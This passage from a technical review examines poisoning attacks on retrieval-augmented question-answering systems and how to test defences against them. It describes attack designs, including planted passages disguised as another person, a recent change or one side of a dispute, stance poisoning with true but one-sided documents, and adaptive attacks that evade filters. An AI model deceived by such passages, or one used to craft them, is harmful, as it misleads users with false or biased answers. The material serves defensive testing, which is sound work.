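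### Extraction as the weak step

Grouping depends on extracting the right answer from each passage, which can fail on ordinary prose. *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) describes a related system for questions derived from RAMDocs, with passages in Chinese and English. The system extracts an answer from each passage and groups matching answers by fixed rules. It gives the answer if there is one group and reports the conflict if there are several.

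With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the system answered 96.7% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 89.0% for the better of two methods that read all the passages in one call. But the passages stated their answers in a few fixed phrases, so a simple pattern-matching program scored 100%.

Kang and colleagues then removed those phrases from 100 of the questions. Their system fell to 30.0%, while the two single-call methods scored 65.0% and 68.0%. When the researchers supplied the correct answer for each passage, the same grouping rules scored 100% again, so answer extraction caused the failures.

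The study covers one small model, and its scores aren't comparable with those on RAMDocs itself. Its system also groups passages only by answer, so it can't tell whether two different answers are about two people or one. Grouping by person requires the model to extract more from each passage, which creates more room for error. An operator should check this step on real passages before relying on any rule applied after it.

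### Recognising the type of conflict

If a system could identify why its passages disagreed, it could use that to determine whether to report every answer or choose one. Cattan and colleagues tested five models on identifying the type of conflict in their 458 queries, and accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 65.3%. Compared with ordinary instructions, the share of appropriate responses rose on average by 5.5 points when the model identified the type and answered in one step, by 9 points when it identified the type first, and by 24 points when it was given the true type.

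The gains differed greatly by type. The table gives the share of appropriate responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary instructions | Model identifies type first | True type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Several compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Disputed opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

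Nearly all the improvement from identifying the type of conflict first came from real disputes, where the model had often given only one side. It didn't help with ambiguous questions, where the usual error was to give a single answer, such as naming the world's largest airport by area without mentioning the busiest by passengers. Performance fell slightly when there was no conflict, perhaps because a model that looks for disagreement sometimes wrongly finds it.

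These results give little information about poisoning, because only 5 of the 67 queries in the row for outdated or false information involved falsehoods. Even when the model was told the true type, which indicates that some source is wrong but not which one, about a fifth of its responses to those 67 queries were inappropriate.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Passages often disagree even when a question is unambiguous and nobody has attacked the collection. For *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) ran about 1,500 unambiguous questions through Google and had annotators read up to ten results for each. About 25% of the questions drew more than one answer, and 10% drew at least three. Answers conflicted for almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" and about 20% of those beginning with "who".

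Passages retrieved for ambiguous questions probably conflict more often. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports more than one detected conflict for about 68% of 1,000 ambiguous questions, though it defined and detected conflicts differently.

Disagreement between passages is therefore a poor sign of poisoning on its own. Suppose attackers target one question in 1,000, and a detector flags every question whose retrieved passages give different answers. It would flag about 250 of the 999 untargeted questions, even if all of them were unambiguous, so only about one flag in 250 would be correct. It would also miss any attack that filled the whole top-k, because the planted passages would all agree.

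Liu and colleagues asked their annotators how they chose the correct answer when results conflicted. The annotators' most common reason was that more passages supported it than any other answer, which is evidently the same shortcut the models use. Trust in the source and common sense came next, and fewer annotators relied on dates.

Only one annotator labelled each question in the dataset, though one of the researchers agreed with 88% of the annotators' answers in a check of 50 questions. If an annotator followed the majority of passages, a system that does the same will score well even if the majority is wrong. A poisoning test therefore needs correct answers from a source other than the retrieved passages.

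### Planted passages that imitate a valid disagreement

An attacker can also choose which type of conflict a planted passage appears to create. A system that identifies the type and responds as Cattan and colleagues recommend would treat the passage as follows.

| How the passage presents the false answer | Recommended response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As true of another person, place or meaning | Report all the answers | The false answer appears as a valid reading |
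| As a recent change | Prefer the newest information | The false answer replaces the true one |
| As one side of a dispute | Summarise both sides neutrally | The false answer gets equal standing |
| As a plain contradiction | Ignore the inaccurate source | The attack fails if the system knows which source is wrong |

CorruptRAG already works by imitating a recent change. The other imitations are inferred from the recommended responses, and experiments would need to show how often they succeed. Better recognition of conflict types wouldn't necessarily stop these attacks, because each poisoned passage is written to look like a legitimate conflict. The system has to check the claim that makes the passage look legitimate. For example, it could check whether the second person exists, who announced the change, or whether any recognised expert holds the disputed view.

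### True passages that support one side

An attacker can bias an answer without planting any falsehoods. Both sides of a contested question have true arguments, so adding many true passages for one side may be enough. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this stance poisoning in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. Checking each claim doesn't reveal the attack, because each claim is correct.

They tested it on 210 questions about 42 controversial topics. For each topic, they added two to seven documents that argued for one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252. Another model then scored each answer +1 if it was in favour, 0 if neutral and −1 if against, and the stance score is the average.

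| Planted share of documents on the topic | Stance score, planted in favour | Stance score, planted against |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The score was +0.043 with no planted documents. A score of +0.373 means about 78 more answers were in favour than against. These results are for Claude Opus 4.8, and four other models also shifted towards the planted side.

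The retriever selected the planted documents disproportionately often, so an operator who measured only their share of the collection would underestimate their influence. They made up 18.9% of the documents on a topic but supplied an average of 1.7 of the five passages the model read when they argued in favour, and 1.4 when they argued against.

As a defence, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to classify each retrieved passage as for, against or neutral. The system then selects two passages for, two against and one neutral from the top 20, searching down to rank 50 if a category has too few. In the prompt, the system also tells the answering model that the passages may be one-sided and instructs it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. At the highest level of poisoning, the full defence moved the scores from +0.373 to +0.024 and from −0.325 to +0.019. The prompt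 instruction alone moved them only to +0.256 and −0.291, so most of the improvement came from selecting the passages.

Selecting passages for varied content was less effective. It let through slightly fewer planted passages than balanced selection did, but when the planted passages argued against, the score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balanced selection without the added instruction. Passages can differ in wording and argument and still all support the same side.

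An average stance score near zero doesn't show that each answer was balanced, because one-sided answers in opposite directions cancel out. But when there was no attack, a separate model rated the answers' coverage of arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The defence therefore seems to have improved individual answers as well as the average stance.

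Balanced selection limits how many passages an attacker can place on one side but doesn't check who wrote them. Planted passages still filled about half of the two places reserved for their side. An attacker could also make the opposing side look weak by planting poor arguments for it. The experiment did not test this attack, and a language model wrote all the planted documents.

On a factual question, the same selection rule would help an attacker. Suppose 18 of the top 20 passages are correct and two planted ones contradict them. A random choice of five would include at least one planted passage about 45% of the time and both about 5% of the time, but the balanced rule would always include both. An operator should therefore use the rule only for contested questions, and should not rely on the retrieved passages alone to identify them.

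## Testing the whole system before relying on it

A safeguard that helps with one kind of question can do harm with another, as balanced selection does. An operator therefore needs to test the complete system, with its real reader, instructions and safeguards, on several kinds of question and at several strengths of attack.

### A test plan

In the first stage, the tester chooses the passages the reader receives. Suppose the system gives the reader twelve. The tester sets the number of planted passages and the number of genuine ones that state the true answer, then fills the remaining places with passages that are on topic but state no answer. An added planted passage then replaces one of these filler passages, whereas in the PoisonedRAG experiments it removed a genuine one. The table shows how the number of planted passages compares with the number of genuine ones.

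| Planted passages | 1 genuine | 3 genuine | 5 genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| 1 | Level | Minority | Minority |
| 3 | Majority | Level | Minority |
| 5 | Majority | Majority | Level |

The tester runs the last two rows twice, once with near-identical planted passages and once with passages that share only the false answer. A safeguard that works only against the near-identical passages is just matching text. One no-attack cell should also contain genuine passages that nearly duplicate one another, to check that the system doesn't delete them.

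The tester then runs the whole grid on single-answer questions and again on ambiguous questions with two valid answers. For each ambiguous question, the genuine passages in the table support one valid answer, one further passage supports the other, and the planted passages contradict the first. This makes 36 combinations, or 7,200 responses with 200 questions of each type. The tester should use the same questions in every cell and run everything with and without the safeguards. A few extra cells with no genuine passages test what happens when nothing contradicts the planted ones, in which case declining to answer is often the best response.

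This stage can't test safeguards that act before the reader gets its passages, such as alternative queries or a cap on passages from one origin. So in the second stage, the tester plants documents in a full copy of the collection, asks questions in users' own words, and logs what reaches the reader. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) is a good model. It used complete Wikipedia collections of 2.7 and 5.2 million passages and compared attacks using the same questions, number of planted passages and retrieval depth. It also measured how many planted passages the retriever returned before any defence acted, which shows whether an attack failed at retrieval or later.

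### Figures to report together

A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR means little without three other figures: accuracy when there is no attack, the share of valid answers kept on ambiguous questions, and the share of questions the system declines, both with and without an attack. The defence in *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cut average ASR from 27.5% to 2.1%, but it also declined 40% of questions when there was no attack.

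If the system filters passages, the report should also give the share of genuine passages it removes at the setting the operator will use. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences and found that 12 omitted this figure.

Suppose a tester asks 100 ambiguous questions, each with two valid answers. The first valid answer always has several supporting passages, but for 70 questions the second has only one. One planted passage reaches the reader for 40 questions, and two reach it for another 40. The undefended system lists every answer it finds, while the defence drops any answer that only one passage supports.

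| Invented results | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy without attack, if any valid answer counts | 100% | 100% |
| Share of valid answers kept | 100% | 65% |
| Questions that get both valid answers | 100% | 30% |
| Refusals | 0% | 0% |

The defence halves the attack success rate and leaves ordinary accuracy and refusals unchanged, but it drops 70 of the 200 valid answers. This loss appears only in the two rows about valid answers. If a second planted passage reached the reader in every case where one did before, the attack success rate would return to 80%.

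### The 2025 benchmark

The broadest comparison of published methods is *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who designed CorruptRAG. It tests 13 attacks and seven defences. Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a chosen false answer, and the other six try to make it refuse to answer. The benchmark also covers six more elaborate RAG designs, multi-turn chat, systems that retrieve images, and agents.

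The next table gives results for two of the attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG: ASR | Accuracy | Reworded CorruptRAG: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| InstructRAG (the reader explains its use of the passages) | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
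| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Filter for unusually long vectors | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

Only TrustRAG consistently resisted attacks. Across the five standard datasets, it kept the attack success rate between 2% and 11% for all seven attacks that push a false answer. But its accuracy was often more than 20 points lower than that of an undefended system that was not under attack, and its logs show that its first filter often removed every passage, even when all of them were genuine.

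TrustRAG's reader may have been answering mostly from memory. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attacks on collections with 5 or 30 added genuine passages per targeted question. Under PoisonedRAG, these additions raised the undefended system's accuracy from 27% to 65% and 89% respectively, but TrustRAG's only from 68% to 71% and 73%. With 30 added passages, both systems had an ASR of 3%, so the defence lowered accuracy by 16 points without stopping any more attacks. The reader can't answer questions about invented events from memory, and *CamoDocs* found that TrustRAG's accuracy collapsed on them.

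RobustRAG's results suggest that reading passages separately limits CorruptRAG, as expected, but the attack still succeeded 55% of the time on MS-MARCO. In both attacks shown in the table, planted passages filled at least 90% of the top-five places, so these figures are weak evidence about cases where false passages are a minority among genuine ones. The tests with enlarged collections don't isolate the effect of genuine passages either, because the added passages also pushed planted ones out of the top five.

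Many of the more elaborate designs were vulnerable to the same planted passages. The attacks were less effective against a design that retrieves only when the model is unsure, and in multi-turn chat, where the system rewrites the question before searching.

None of the 15 datasets tests ambiguous questions. The scoring checks each response for one correct answer and one attacker's answer, so it would not show when a defence drops valid minority answers.

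### Noticing a planted passage may not be enough

Yu and colleagues argue that instructing the reader model to look for contradictions is an unreliable safeguard. They tested this with DeepSeek-Chat on 50 questions from Natural Questions and 50 from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. They told the model to check the passages for contradictions, ignore suspicious information, and prefer "I don't know" when it found a conflict. ASR fell from 34% to 24%. According to the paper, the model still endorsed the false claims even though its written reasoning identified contradictions in the evidence.

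The remaining 24% shows that the instruction did not solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. The paper does not count how many of the 24 failures followed reasoning that had flagged the planted passage, and a model can notice that two passages conflict without knowing which one is false. The figures are also inconsistent. The model reportedly answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions, and the scoring rules count that answer as rejecting the claim, so the two groups should not overlap, yet 82% and 24% add up to 106%.

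A tester can check the explanation directly by recording whether each response identifies the planted passage as suspect, then calculating the attack success rate (ASR) separately for the responses that do. If that rate stays high, a warning in the model's reasoning doesn't show that its final answer is reliable.

### How many questions are enough

In PoisonedRAG's best-known result, the attack succeeded on 97 of 100 questions. If those questions are a random sample of the ones an attacker might choose, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 92% to 99%. The table gives Wilson intervals for other results.

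| Measured ASR | Interval with 100 questions | Interval with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–4% | 0–1% |
| 10% | 6–17% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| 97% | 92–99% | 95–98% |

Gaps of a few points between methods tested on 100 questions are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and 11 of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym reviewed used exactly 100 questions per dataset. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in ASR from 10% to 5%, an evaluation needs about 430 questions per method if each method gets different questions. Testing both methods on the same questions usually reduces that number, because only the questions on which their results differ affect the comparison. If two defences differ on ten questions, an 8 to 2 split could easily be chance, but a 9 to 1 split probably isn't.

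Running the same questions repeatedly averages out variation in the reader's responses, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. In a grid of 36 cells, about two will have 95% intervals that miss the true value by chance, so a surprising result in one cell needs a second run before anyone acts on it.

These intervals account only for chance in the choice of questions. Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.0% for their basic defence on 50 SciFact questions, and the upper end of the interval was only about 11%, but the ASR was 46.9% on a second sample of about 100. They explain that the second sample's questions retrieved more planted passages, and that more of those passages agreed with one another. Because this difference is so large, it is essential to log how many planted passages reached the reader in every test.

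### An attacker who knows the defence

The existing attacks that a defence stops may all have been designed by people who didn't know about it. Once an operator deploys a published method, an attacker can read how it works and practise attacking a copy.

Kumar and Sahaym showed that a filter's test results can depend heavily on an incidental feature of the planted text. In at least 8 of the 21 evaluations, the planted passages contained the target question word for word. When they removed the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else, the retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share missed by RAGuard, a filter described earlier, rose from 19% to 76%. An attacker who knew what Kumar and Sahaym's own filter looked for got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

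Coordinated passages especially threaten defences that treat agreement as a sign of truth. Yu and colleagues' defence rejects claims that other documents don't support, and they tested it against attackers who knew this. When several planted documents supported one another, 70.3% of the planted claims passed the check. They also report an attack success rate of 8–10% for this attack, but they calculated it from other rates rather than measuring it directly.

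In a fair test, the attacking team gets the defence's code and thresholds, a fixed number of documents to plant, and a way to check whether each document reached the language model. The team should develop its attack on one set of questions and use a different set for the final score. The operator should judge the defence by its worst result across all attacks, including those that try to make it delete genuine passages.

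### Common faults in published tests

Two common faults in testing are using a tiny collection, as in the ToxicRAG tests, and letting planted passages fill nearly every place in the top-k, as in PoisonedRAG's main experiment.

Many evaluations use old readers. *GuardRAG*, from October 2026, used Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, as its default reader, though it also tested GPT-5. PaLM 2, PoisonedRAG's main reader, is no longer available, so nobody can repeat that experiment exactly. Results also depend on which model writes the planted passages. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 62% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages and 84% when GPT-4.1 did. Testing with a weaker model writing the passages can therefore make a system look safer than it is. An operator should repeat the test whenever the reader changes or attackers gain access to better models.

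People need to check automatic judges, especially when ASR is low. If a judge wrongly counts 3% of failed attacks as successes, a true ASR of 2% will appear as about 5%. In the 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o-mini was the default reader, wrote many of the planted passages and judged the answers, so the judge may have shared the reader's mistakes.

Yu and colleagues checked their judge by having three people label 100 responses. They report two disagreements in the text, in which the judge counted a hedged answer as a success and the people did not, but their table shows only one, in the opposite direction. Agreement was high either way, but a judge and a person are evidently most likely to differ on hedged answers. The tester should decide how to score these answers before the test, and have people review every reported success if there are only a few.
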